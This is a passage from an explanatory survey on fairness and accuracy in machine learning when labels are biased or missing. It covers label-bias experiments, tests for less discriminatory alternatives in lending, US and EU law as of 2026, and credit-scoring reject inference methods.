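In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), researchers at Oracle Labs, tested the trade-off on data for which they had the true labels. They distinguish four regimes, depending on whether the sample of people is biased and whether the labels are biased. They complain that researchers often acknowledge biased labels when they design a fair model, but then evaluate it as if the labels were correct.

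They generated some of their data from scratch, making the true labels independent of group. They also used COMPAS, records of criminal defendants in one Florida county that show whether each person was recorded as reoffending within two years. They treated these outcomes as the truth and made biased copies by randomly changing some of them, with a probability that depended on the defendant's group. The original rates of reoffending differed between the groups, so they also made a version of the test data with equal rates.

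Wick and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels with three that aimed for statistical parity. One added a penalty for unequal selection rates in the training data. Another used reweighing, which weights the training cases so that group and label are unrelated. The third, a new method, also learned from unlabelled cases. They measured accuracy with a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

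The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, in line with the usual claim of a trade-off. But when the researchers scored the same models against the true labels, the fairer ones were more accurate, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

In the version of COMPAS with unequal true rates, however, the fairness methods lowered accuracy when there was little label bias, even against the labels that the researchers had declared true, because they enforced an equality that didn't exist. As label bias increased, the same methods eventually began to raise accuracy. So equal selection can raise or lower true accuracy, depending on how much of the recorded gap comes from label bias.

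In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group, while the two that enforced parity on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. All three lost accuracy, even when measured against the biased labels.

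Only the new method kept the selection rates almost equal. It is semi-supervised, which means that it learns from labelled and unlabelled cases together. It minimizes

ordinary loss on labelled cases + η × (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label for the two groups among the unlabelled cases, and η sets the weight of the penalty. If the averages are 30% and 50%, the squared gap is 0.04. The method can use unlabelled cases because the penalty depends on predictions and not on outcomes. It was more accurate than the ordinary classifier at every level of selection bias, whichever labels the researchers used to score it.

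The fairness penalty could be useful when labels are selective, because a lender has the applications of the people it refused and could calculate the penalty over everyone who applied. The lender would still have to assume that the groups' true repayment rates are equal among all applicants. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* called the assumption that the unlabelled data is fair a critical limitation.

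Another reviewer argued that the paper might be attacking a straw man, because most earlier fairness papers either assume correct labels or accept that they are measuring accuracy against biased ones, without confusing the two. The reviewer also pointed out that Fish, Kun and Lelkes had already evaluated fair models by simulating label bias. After the researchers replied, the reviewer conceded that confusion about label bias might be more common than they had assumed. The published version says that Fish and colleagues used data simulation for the same reason.

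The result may also seem circular, because if we assume that the truth is fair, it's not surprising that fairer models can be closer to it. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a fair model can still be inaccurate, since random guessing is also fair. The employer's two policies with 80% accuracy illustrate this. The assumption makes a gain in accuracy possible, and the experiments show that some ordinary methods can achieve it.

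### When equal selection recovers the truth

In *How to be fair?* (2023), Favier, Calders and colleagues explain mathematically why the two kinds of bias had such different effects. They imagine a world that satisfies some fairness criterion, and a biased process that turns that world into the data we see.

Label bias changes people's labels but not the people or their features, so a model selects the same share of each group in the biased data as in the fair world. If the groups' true rates are equal, a model that predicts the truth will therefore select the groups at equal rates in the biased data too, and aiming for statistical parity pushes a model in the right direction. Favier and colleagues point out that the model still has to change its decisions about the right people.

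Selection bias changes who appears in the data, so the argument no longer holds. Suppose each of two groups has 600 people, half with strong applications and half with weak ones. In each group, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones are qualified, so half the group is qualified. A model that selects all the strong applicants and none of the weak ones selects 50% of each group and classifies 80% of people correctly. Now suppose the dataset is missing a random half of the second group's qualified members.

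| Second group | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Share selected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Those in the dataset | 180 | 270 | 40% |

The model now appears unfair to the second group, although its decisions have not changed. One way to reach 50% in the dataset is to also select a sixth of the group's weak applicants. Applied to the whole group, this rule selects 350 of the 600 people, or 58%, and only ten of the 50 extra people are qualified. The model's accuracy in the second group falls from 80% to 75%. Wick and colleagues saw this kind of overcorrection. Their semi-supervised method avoided it by measuring selection rates in data without selection bias.

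The opposite can also happen. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, simulated a process in which weaker members of the disadvantaged group were more likely to drop out of the data. Those who remained were unusually strong, so models appeared to treat the group better than they really did.

Reweighing should suit selection bias better, because in theory it can reverse the change that selection makes to the data. But in experiments by Favier and colleagues, it performed worse than they expected. They couldn't fully explain why, but suspected that random forests, the type of classifier they used, respond weakly to changes in the weights.

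Favier and colleagues show that we can sometimes partly tell from the data which bias produced them. They use an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women with different degrees. All the men with doctorates have positive labels, and all the men with only bachelor's degrees have negative ones. If someone had changed the men's labels at random, without regard to their degrees, both groups would contain exceptions. The men's labels must therefore be correct, and their true rate of positive labels is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have positive labels, so at most a third of the women's true positives can have been changed to negatives. The recorded rate for women is 27%, so their true rate is at most 41%. This is below the men's 71%, so label bias of this kind can't have produced these data from equal true rates.

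This test assumes that the changes don't depend on people's degrees, and passing it still leaves much uncertain. A second invented dataset passes, but its shared true rate could be anything from one-third to two-thirds. Favier and colleagues conclude that without prior information or assumptions, nobody can determine which selection cutoffs are best for the fair world.

Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at a symposium held during the machine learning conference ICML, tries to work with this uncertainty. Liou argues that the trade-off comes partly from treating an observed label as if it were the thing it was meant to measure. The method assumes that the sample of people is unbiased, but that some of their labels have been changed at rates that depend on group. It uses a minimax approach, which aims to do as well as possible in the worst case, by minimizing the error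 on the recorded labels minus a correction that has an exact formula. Liou reports that the method can be trained with only biased data, and that it improved both accuracy and fairness against the unbiased labels in partly simulated tests. Like the penalty used by Wick and colleagues, it needs an assumption about how the bias arose.

### Data with two sets of labels

Researchers who simulate label bias choose how it works. A few datasets instead contain human judgements alongside the outcomes people were trying to predict. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one with 856 students. Other researchers had shown people descriptions of the students and asked them to predict how each would do at school. *ABCFair* trained models on these predictions, then tested the models against both the predictions and the students' actual results.

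Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. Methods that seemed to offer a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the results, so a school that chose a method by the usual test, against the guesses, might have picked a poor one. This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people made the biased judgements. But 856 students is a small sample, and Defrance and colleagues note that such datasets are rare. They also expect some bias to remain in the actual results, which they treat only as less biased than the guesses.

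Legast and colleagues took student records in which male and female students had similar results, and assumed that these represented a fair world. They then added bias, for example by lowering the male students' marks before reapplying the pass mark. When they tested models on the original labels, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One of their sources was the data collection that the 856 students came from, so the two studies are not fully independent.

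The strongest support for the assumption that groups are equal comes from a hiring experiment. Economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities and recorded which ones got callbacks. They made the résumés comparable except for the applicant's age, so employers who ignored age should have called back the same share of each age group. Instead, employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones.

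In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used these data to train models that predict callbacks. They tested a common remedy, resampling the training data until the age groups have equal callback rates. The resulting models seemed fair when judged by the recorded callbacks. The researchers then estimated how strongly age had affected each decision and used the estimates to correct the labels. They changed callbacks to rejections for the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age, and rejections to callbacks for the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until the rates were equal. The same models had a disparity of about 10 percentage points when judged by the corrected labels.

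We can work out from the experiment's design roughly how many labels need to change, but Sariola and colleagues had to estimate whose. Even a corrected label shows only whether an employer who ignores age would call the applicant back, not whether the applicant would have done the job well.

### Gains that come from a poor comparison

A finding that fairness improves accuracy can also be an artefact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical model where minority patients make up 10% of the training data but 30% of patients in the region where doctors will use it. An ordinary model gives the minority too little weight. A fairness constraint may increase that weight and so improve the model's accuracy across the region. But the developers could have got the same benefit or more by weighting minority patients more heavily in training,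 without a fairness constraint.

Asiaee and Aryan recommend making this correction before measuring what fairness costs. Raising the minority's weight all the way to 30% is usually not best, because the model would then rely too heavily on a small number of patients. They set the weight at

(1 − γ) × 30% + γ × 10%,

where γ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the minority sample is small or the groups are similar. With γ = 0.25, the minority gets 25% of the total weight. Any accuracy that a fairness constraint still costs, compared with this better baseline, is closer to its true price.

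Asiaee and Aryan's analysis assumes that the labels are correct and only the group proportions are wrong. It therefore doesn't explain the gains that Wick and colleagues found under label bias in the data they generated from scratch, where the training and test data had the same mix of groups. Still, researchers who report such a gain should check the ordinary model's training data first. Asiaee and Aryan also cite a 2020 proof by Blum and Stangl that, under certain kinds of label or selection bias, training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier, so in those cases the gain does come from the constraint.

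### Varying the assumption

Cooper and Abrams think calling the problem a trade-off is a choice. If the labels contain past discrimination, they argue, trading fairness against accuracy means trading fairness against past unfairness. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that, of the two, only fairness needs a justification.

One example from Liu and colleagues is a bank that denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. The problem with the labels depends on what the model is meant to predict. If it learns to copy the bank's decisions, those applicants have wrong labels. If it learns to predict repayment, they have no labels unless the bank counts each refusal as a default. Liu and colleagues study the fairness-accuracy frontier with this added problem of missing labels.

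The criticism of biased labels is persuasive where there is evidence of bias, but it can't show that a particular set of labels is biased. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the relationship between true and biased labels is generally unknown, and that the true labels are difficult to learn without further assumptions. Every result here in favour of fairer models depends on an assumption about the bias, whether the researchers programmed the bias, inferred it from a second set of labels or built equality into an experiment. Treating the records as correct is also an assumption, although papers that do so don't always state it.

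Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers state such assumptions and test how much their conclusions depend on them. The employer with recorded rates of 50% and 30% could try this. Suppose it selects 250 people from each group, and the extra 100 from the second group include everyone the assessors wrongly marked down.

| Qualified people marked down | Cost according to the records | True change in accuracy |
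|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 10-point gain |
| 50 | 10 points | None |
| 0 | 10 points | 10-point loss |

Equal selection improves accuracy if more than half of the extra people selected are qualified. To find out, the employer could reassess a random sample of the people it recorded as unqualified, using assessors who don't know each person's group.

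## A test for fairer models when labels are missing

An employer can reassess people it turned down, but a court or regulator usually has to judge a model from existing records. In a US discrimination case, it may have to decide whether another model would have served the same purpose with less harm to a group. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. The term comes from the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes three steps that courts generally follow:

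1. The plaintiff shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff shows that another practice would serve the same goal with less disparate impact, and that the defendant could have found it without undue hardship.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that developers can often build many equally accurate models that select different people, then choose one with less disparate impact. If fairness always reduced accuracy, plaintiffs would rarely get past the third step. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared models retrained on resampled data. The highest and lowest disparate impact were often about 20% apart, while accuracy barely changed. The main exception was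 random forests trained on US mortgage data, where choosing the model with the least disparate impact could lower accuracy by about 5%.

### The law in late 2026

Whether a plaintiff can use this argument now depends on the field and the state. For employment, Congress wrote the test into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. For lending, the test rested on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test from Regulation B in April 2026, and the rule now states that the "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability, does not apply under the Act. The change took effect on July 21.

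Two lawsuits challenge the revised rule. Fair housing groups and two companies filed one in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

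Some states are moving the other way. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

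The EU AI Act's accuracy duty is different because it doesn't depend on whether a better model exists. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions to declare that level and the metrics behind it. It doesn't specify whether the figure must cover people whose outcomes nobody saw, so a lender might declare its model's accuracy on labelled cases only.

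The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, kept this wording but delayed the duty. The duty now applies from December 2, 2027 for a group of uses that includes credit assessment and employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Auditors need to know who belongs to each group to compare them, and the amendment also widens an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

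### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liu and colleagues turn the search for a less discriminatory alternative into a calculation. They describe a model by three numbers: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. For a lender that refuses everyone predicted to default, write D = 1 for a refusal and G for the applicant's group. Then

error rate in group g = P(D ≠ Y* | G = g)

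gap = P(D = 1 | first group) − P(D = 1 | second group).

A gap of zero is statistical parity. Liu and colleagues also allow other measures, and accuracy and fairness don't have to use the same one.

One model beats another if its error rate is no higher in either group, its gap is no larger in size, and at least one of these three measures is better. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the models that no other model beats. Suppose the existing model has error rates of 10% for the first group and 12% for the second, with a gap of 10 points. A model with the same error rates and a gap of 6 points beats it. A model with error rates of 8% and 13% and a gap of 2 points doesn't, because it is less accurate for the second group. Liu and colleagues count any model that beats the existing one as a less discriminatory alternative.

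A frontier model has the lowest possible weighted total of the three numbers for some choice of weights. It decides each type of applicant, meaning everyone with the same recorded features, by choosing whichever decision adds less to that total. Under the paper's assumptions, this rules out any model that decides some types by chance. (Random approval has a benefit that this calculation leaves out, which is that it reveals outcomes.)

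We get the ordinary Pareto frontier if we ignore the gap and compare only error rates. The fairness-accuracy frontier can also include models that are less accurate for both groups but fairer. Liu and colleagues show that the two frontiers usually coincide only when every model on the Pareto frontier has a gap of zero, in which case fairness and accuracy don't conflict.

### The same guess for every model

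When labels are missing, the lender still knows the gap but not the error rates. Without assumptions, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted could be anything from 0% to 100% for each type in each group. A completion is a set of guesses about these shares, one for each type in each group.

A completion determines the error rates of the existing model and every possible rival, and so determines the frontier. Comparing the existing model with the frontier is valid only if both use the same completion. For example, 100 applicants have the same recorded features, and the existing model predicts that all of them would default. Loan officers can override the model, and they funded 60 of these applicants, of whom 55 repaid and 5 defaulted. They refused the other 40. An alternative model predicts that all 100 would repay. A second type of applicant has the same numbers, but both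 models predict repayment for everyone in it.

| | Errors of the existing model | Errors of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Type on which they differ | 55 to 95 | 5 to 45 |
| Type on which they agree | 5 to 45 | 5 to 45 |
| Both types | 60 to 140 | 10 to 90 |

The alternative always makes at least 10 fewer errors than the existing model, even though the ranges of their possible totals overlap. Under any single completion, the 40 unseen people of the second type add the same number of errors to both totals. The existing model could make 60 errors while the alternative makes 90 only if those 40 people all repaid when we scored one model and all defaulted when we scored the other.

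Liu and colleagues also describe the set of all results that would be on the frontier under some completion. Different points in that set may need different completions, so the set as a whole isn't a frontier that could occur.

### The hardest case to beat

An auditor has to check only one of the infinitely many completions, the one that fills in every missing label with the existing model's own decision. Here the model predicted default for all 100 applicants, so we assume that all 40 unseen people would have defaulted.

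| Unseen people who would have defaulted | Errors if the model predicts default | Errors if it predicts repayment | Lead of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

Each unseen person who would have repaid adds one error to the existing model's total and removes one from the alternative's, so the alternative's lead grows by two. The lead is therefore 10 plus twice the number of such people, and can't fall below 10.

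Liu and colleagues call this completion "least favorable" because it gives any rival the smallest possible advantage. It inflates the existing model's measured accuracy, from 90% to 94% in the earlier example, but here the inflation is deliberate. If a rival wins even when the existing model is counted as correct on every unseen case, the missing outcomes can't change that result.

The same completion is hardest for both groups. This leads to the paper's main theorem on missing labels, which is that the existing model is on the frontier under some completion if and only if it is on the frontier under this one.

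To check this, Liu and colleagues fill in the missing labels and take a weighted total of the two error rates and the gap. For each type of applicant, they calculate how much this total would fall if the model reversed its decision, counting zero if it would rise. They average these amounts over all applicants and add a penalty if a larger gap would lower the total. They then find the weights that minimize the result, with the two groups' weights adding up to one, and call the minimum J*. If J* is zero, there are weights for which no reversal would lower the total, so the model could be on the frontier.

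### A guaranteed improvement

If J* is above zero, the model can't be on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes were. In that case, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative model that lowers the error rate in both groups by at least J* for every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap. No model at least as fair as the existing one has a larger guaranteed improvement for both groups.

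This is much more useful than knowing that each completion has some better model, because those models might all differ, and a court wouldn't know which one the lender should have used. The alternative also doesn't take group membership as an input, which matters where the law restricts the use of protected attributes.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the 100 people in the example include 40 from the first group and 60 from the second.

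| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid / defaulted / unseen | 22 / 2 / 16 | 33 / 3 / 24 |
| Errors if the model predicts default | at least 22 | at least 33 |
| Errors if it predicts repayment | at most 18 | at most 27 |
| Guaranteed fall in the group's error rate | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Approval rate before the change | 50% | 40% |
| Approval rate after the change | 58% | 52% |

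Approving this type lowers both error rates by at least 0.8 points and narrows the gap from 10 points to 6. J* is therefore at least 0.8 points, and could be higher if changing other decisions would also help. If 70 of the 100 people belonged to the first group and 30 to the second, the same change would widen the gap to 18 points. It would then be an acceptable alternative only if combined with other changes that brought the gap back to 10 points or less.

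Reversing the model's decision for a type of applicant is certain to reduce errors only if the recorded outcomes that contradict the model make up more than half of all applicants of that type, including those with no recorded outcome. Here they make up 55 of 100. If the officers had funded fewer than half of these applicants, even a perfect repayment record could not have guaranteed an improvement for this type. For J* to be above zero, each group must have at least one type that meets this condition. A lender that approves a third of its applicants may therefore pass the test easily because it has seen so few outcomes.

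Passing doesn't show that a model is efficient. Suppose that of another 100 applicants, 30 repaid, 10 defaulted and 60 are unseen, and the model again predicts default for all of them. If every unseen applicant would default, predicting repayment would produce 70 errors and the existing model only 30, so an improvement isn't guaranteed. But only a quarter of comparable funded applicants defaulted, and a limit of the kind Rambachan and colleagues use can change the result. If unseen applicants are at most twice as likely to default, no more than 30 of the 60 would default. Predicting repayment then makes at most 40 errors, and the existing model makes at least 60.

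The test resolves every doubt in favor of the existing model, which suits a case in which the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists. It would be less suitable for a regulator who wanted the lender to show that its model was efficient, because the test is most lenient where the lender has collected the fewest outcomes.

### Conditions for the result

The theorem covers only binary outcomes, classification error and statistical parity. Classification error treats refusing a borrower who would have repaid as equal to approving one who defaults. If a default costs a lender three times as much as a mistaken refusal, the guarantee no longer holds, because the alternative in the first example could cost 45 × 3 = 135 units against 55 for the existing model. Liu and colleagues are exploring other measures of loss.

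They also require the data to include some applicants of every type who repaid and some who defaulted. Each type must include members of both groups. A strict cutoff violates the first condition, just as it violates overlap. Comparing two particular models is valid without these conditions, since it only involves counting errors, but the theorem needs them for its claim that the check correctly identifies whether a model could be on the frontier.

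The calculations so far also assume that we know the exact shares of people of each type who repaid, defaulted or went unseen. In a finite sample, one model could appear to make 10 fewer errors than another just by chance. A statistical test for the version without assumptions, the software and the first applications are still in progress, so nobody has yet shown how often real models fail. Like the other methods for missing labels, this one doesn't correct for label bias.

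### If the labels are missing at random

If labels are missing at random and overlap holds, weighting each labelled case by 1/π(X) recovers the frontier itself rather than a set of possible frontiers. In the first example, 60% of the applicants have labels, so each labelled applicant counts as 1.67 people. About 92 of the 100 would then repay and 8 would default. The alternative's lead grows from a guaranteed 10 errors to about 83, and most of that increase comes from the missing-at-random assumption.

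This version works with any measure of loss that meets mild technical conditions, including one that counts a default three times. The alternative's loss would then be about 25 units and the existing model's about 92. So whether the alternative is better for this lender may depend on whether the labels are missing at random.

In its simplest form, the assumption also requires that among people with the same recorded features, group doesn't affect the chance that the outcome is seen. That would fail if loan officers approved one group more readily than the other. Liu and colleagues can handle this by letting the weights also depend on group, provided that people in each group have some chance of having their outcomes seen, whatever their recorded features.

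In practice, the analyst has to estimate π(X). Liu and colleagues split the data into parts and, for each part, estimate π(X) and the other quantities they need from the remaining data. They add a correction that makes the results less sensitive to errors in the estimate of π(X), then test the hypothesis that a less discriminatory alternative does not exist.

When the existing model is on the frontier, the usual test statistic has almost no random variation, so the standard way of setting a cutoff fails. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using different random weights to estimate the model's results and the set of achievable results. A case that counts half as much as usual in one estimate counts one and a half times as much in the other. In large samples, the test then wrongly reports an alternative no more often than the analyst chose to allow, such as 5% of the time.

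### A range of equally good models

The frontier test doesn't allow even a small loss of accuracy in either group. A model that halved the gap but made one extra error in the second group wouldn't count as an alternative. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, allow some loss of accuracy. They take every model of a given kind whose average loss is at most, say, 1% above that of the existing model, and find the smallest and largest disparity among them. They argue for starting from accuracy because a lender can easily name an acceptable default rate but may not know what difference in credit scores between groups is acceptable.

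Their tolerance applies to accuracy over the whole population, so a model in this set could be noticeably less accurate for one group if it is more accurate for the other. Liu and colleagues would not accept such a model as an alternative.

Coston and colleagues also assume that labels are missing at random, with overlap. They train a model on funded applicants to predict the chance of default, then use its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. In another version, they replace the recorded outcomes with predictions too.

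The researchers tested both versions on 7,414 personal loan applications from new customers of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers wanted to reduce the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Because the outcomes of unfunded applicants were unknown, they simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone, using models fitted to a fifth of the applicants.

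In tests on all applicants, both versions reduced the disparity while keeping an AUC similar to that of the benchmark models. In tests on funded applicants only, the disparities looked smaller than they were for every method, and the AUC looked too high for models trained only on funded applicants. An auditor who used only the funded loans could therefore underestimate both the harm and the need for a better model.

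However, the simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works when labels are missing not at random.

Coston and colleagues also audited COMPAS, the commercial risk score given to defendants in the Florida records that Wick and colleagues used. They compared it with simple models that were based on a defendant's age and number of prior offences and had a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

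| Defendants compared | Smallest difference among the similar models | Largest difference among the similar models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those recorded as reoffending | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those not recorded as reoffending | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger difference than any of the similar models on all three measures. It could fall outside their range because it uses up to 137 features and wasn't one of the candidates. Coston and colleagues conclude that COMPAS fails an audit of the business-necessity defence. But the smallest differences in the last two rows are above zero, so none of these simple models could eliminate those differences without a larger loss of accuracy.

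This audit didn't correct for missing labels, because the COMPAS data contain neither outcomes nor features for defendants who stayed in jail. The least favourable completion wouldn't help, since it requires knowing how many people of each type are missing.

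## How lenders infer the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders usually keep the applications of people they reject, so they at least know how many outcomes are missing and for what kinds of applicant. Since the 1970s, credit scorers have tried to use those applications to build better scorecards, which are models that estimate the risk of default from an application. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about rejected applicants.

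One example shows most of the differences. Suppose an existing scorecard places 150 applicants in the same risk band. The lender accepted 100, of whom 10 defaulted, and rejected the other 50.

### Filling in the labels

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a default. The band's default rate then rises from 10% to 40% (60 of 150). The method assumes that the lender never rejected anyone who would have repaid, and a scorecard trained on these labels learns partly to predict rejection. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists it among the well-known benchmarks for newer techniques. The method does little harm if a lender rejects very few people and nearly all of them would have defaulted. Nguyen mentions this case in a review of these methods in *Reject inference in application scorecards* (2016).

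A lender can also look at how rejected applicants handled credit elsewhere. Credit bureaus, which collect borrowing records from many lenders, sell this information. If all 50 rejects got a loan from another lender and 9 of them defaulted on it, the band's default rate becomes 19 of 150, or 12.7%. Unlike the other methods here, this one adds observed outcomes. Crook and Banasik's *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* describes an earlier test on business leases, in which bureau data brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the true one.

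The method assumes that someone who defaults on one loan would have defaulted on the other, although the two may differ in size and interest rate. Applicants whom every lender rejected also have no loan to look up, and they are probably not typical of the rest. Some lenders can't afford or obtain the data, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, suggests also using events after the application, such as a court judgment over another debt.

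Extrapolation needs no outside data. The lender fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to predict the outcomes of the rejected ones, and then fits a second model to everyone. In the version with a cutoff, the lender labels each reject as either repaying or defaulting. With a 50% cutoff, all 50 rejects in the example count as repaying because the model gives them a 10% risk. This lowers the band's default rate from 10% to 6.7%. In a band where 60 of 100 accepted applicants defaulted, the same rule would label all 50 rejects as defaults and raise the rate from 60% to 73%. The cutoff therefore pushes predicted risks towards 0% and 100%. *Reject Inference*, an online guide adapted from a doctoral thesis, notes that this bias remains however much data the lender has.

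Some lenders repeat the procedure until the labels stop changing. Henley objects that this only reinforces the structure of the first model.

A softer version, called fuzzy augmentation, gives each reject a fractional label. A reject with a 10% risk enters the data twice, once as a default with a weight of 0.1 and once as a repayment with a weight of 0.9. The rejects in the example then add five defaults, and the band's rate stays at 10%. In fact, the whole scorecard stays the same if it uses logistic regression, the standard method in lending, which models the log of the odds of default as a weighted sum of the features. The computer fits the weights by solving

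sum of x × (y − p) = 0

for each feature x, where y is a person's label and p the predicted risk. For every reject, y equals p by construction, so the rejects add zero to the sum and the old weights still solve the equation.

Filling in labels for rejected applicants makes the model's estimates look more precise than they are. The software treats these labels as real observations, so Crook and Banasik warn that the standard errors will be too small. Standard errors would fall even if every filled-in label were wrong, yet Nguyen counts a dramatic fall in them among the benefits of reject inference.

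### Parcelling

Parcelling is meant to allow for the possibility that loan officers rejected people because of something that isn't in the file. The lender divides applicants into score bands, finds the default rate among accepted applicants in each band, and multiplies it by a factor greater than one to get a rate for the rejects. In the example, a factor of 1.5 gives the 50 rejects an assumed default rate of 15%, or 7.5 defaults. The lender can give the rejects fractional labels or pick defaulters among them at random, typically seven or eight. It then fits a new scorecard to all applicants.

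| Method | Defaults among the 50 rejects | Default rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejects as defaults | 50 | 40% |
| Bureau data, with 9 defaults elsewhere | 9 | 12.7% |
| Extrapolation with a 50% cutoff | 0 | 6.7% |
| Extrapolation with fractional labels | 5 | 10% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 7.5 | 11.7% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 3 | 15 | 16.7% |

Analysts usually choose higher factors for riskier bands. *Reject Inference* calls them "prudence factors" and points out that nobody can estimate or test them with the lender's own data. A lender that believes its officers are excellent judges can choose a factor of 3, a lender that doubts them can choose 1.1, and both factors will fit the observed repayments equally well.

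Parcelling uses a single value for its multiplier, and the finished scorecard does not show that someone chose that value. Rambachan and colleagues use the same kind of multiplier but report the full range of results it allows.

### Reweighting

Reweighting, which credit scorers also call augmentation, makes each accepted applicant stand for some rejected ones as well, without inventing labels for the rejected applicants. In the example, 100 accepted applicants represent 150 people, so each gets a weight of 1.5. This is the same 1/π(X) weighting that corrects an accuracy estimate, but here the lender uses it to fit the model.

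As before, the weights require labels to be missing at random, with overlap. According to *Reject Inference*, unemployed people never get loans from the French lender it discusses, so no accepted applicant can represent them. Knowing the lender's rule perfectly makes the problem worse, because a model that reproduces every past decision gives each accepted applicant a 100% chance of acceptance. All the weights are then equal, and the rejects have no influence. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, call this a paradox of the method.

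### Selection models

The selection model associated with the economist James Heckman is meant to estimate the effect of hidden information instead of assuming it. It has two equations. The first predicts acceptance from recorded features plus a hidden factor u, and the second predicts repayment from recorded features plus a hidden factor e. If officers noticed things that help predict repayment, u and e will be correlated, with correlation ρ.

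If a lender accepted an applicant whose recorded features gave only a 20% chance of acceptance, something hidden probably helped. The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, which implies that u averages about 1.4 standard deviations above its mean for these accepted applicants. For accepted applicants who had a 90% chance, it averages only 0.2. The expected value of e is ρ times these figures. If ρ is 0.5, the unlikely borrowers have an average hidden advantage of 0.7 in the repayment equation and the likely ones have 0.1. The model estimates ρ from this pattern among the accepted applicants, then removes the hidden advantage from its predictions for everyone.

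Heckman's version suits continuous outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, Banasik and Crook use a bivariate probit model, which estimates the two equations together.

Both versions depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which can't be checked for rejected applicants because the data don't include their repayment outcomes. They also work best when some factor affects acceptance but doesn't directly affect repayment, much as the choice of judge affects release. Nguyen cites several studies that found the corrections unreliable when the assumptions fail, and one simulation in which they didn't help even though the normal distribution was correct.

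If a lender followed its old scorecard exactly, there is no hidden factor u, so the model has nothing to correct. But the labels can still be missing not at random if the old scorecard used a feature that the new one lacks. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the example of new privacy rules that stop a lender from using a feature it had relied on.

### Why extrapolated labels add no information

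A model needs to learn how features relate to outcomes, and a rejected application doesn't include an outcome. The case for extrapolation sounds reasonable because the application does contain facts about a real person.

Suppose that labels are missing at random, so that

P(default | X, accepted) = P(default | X).

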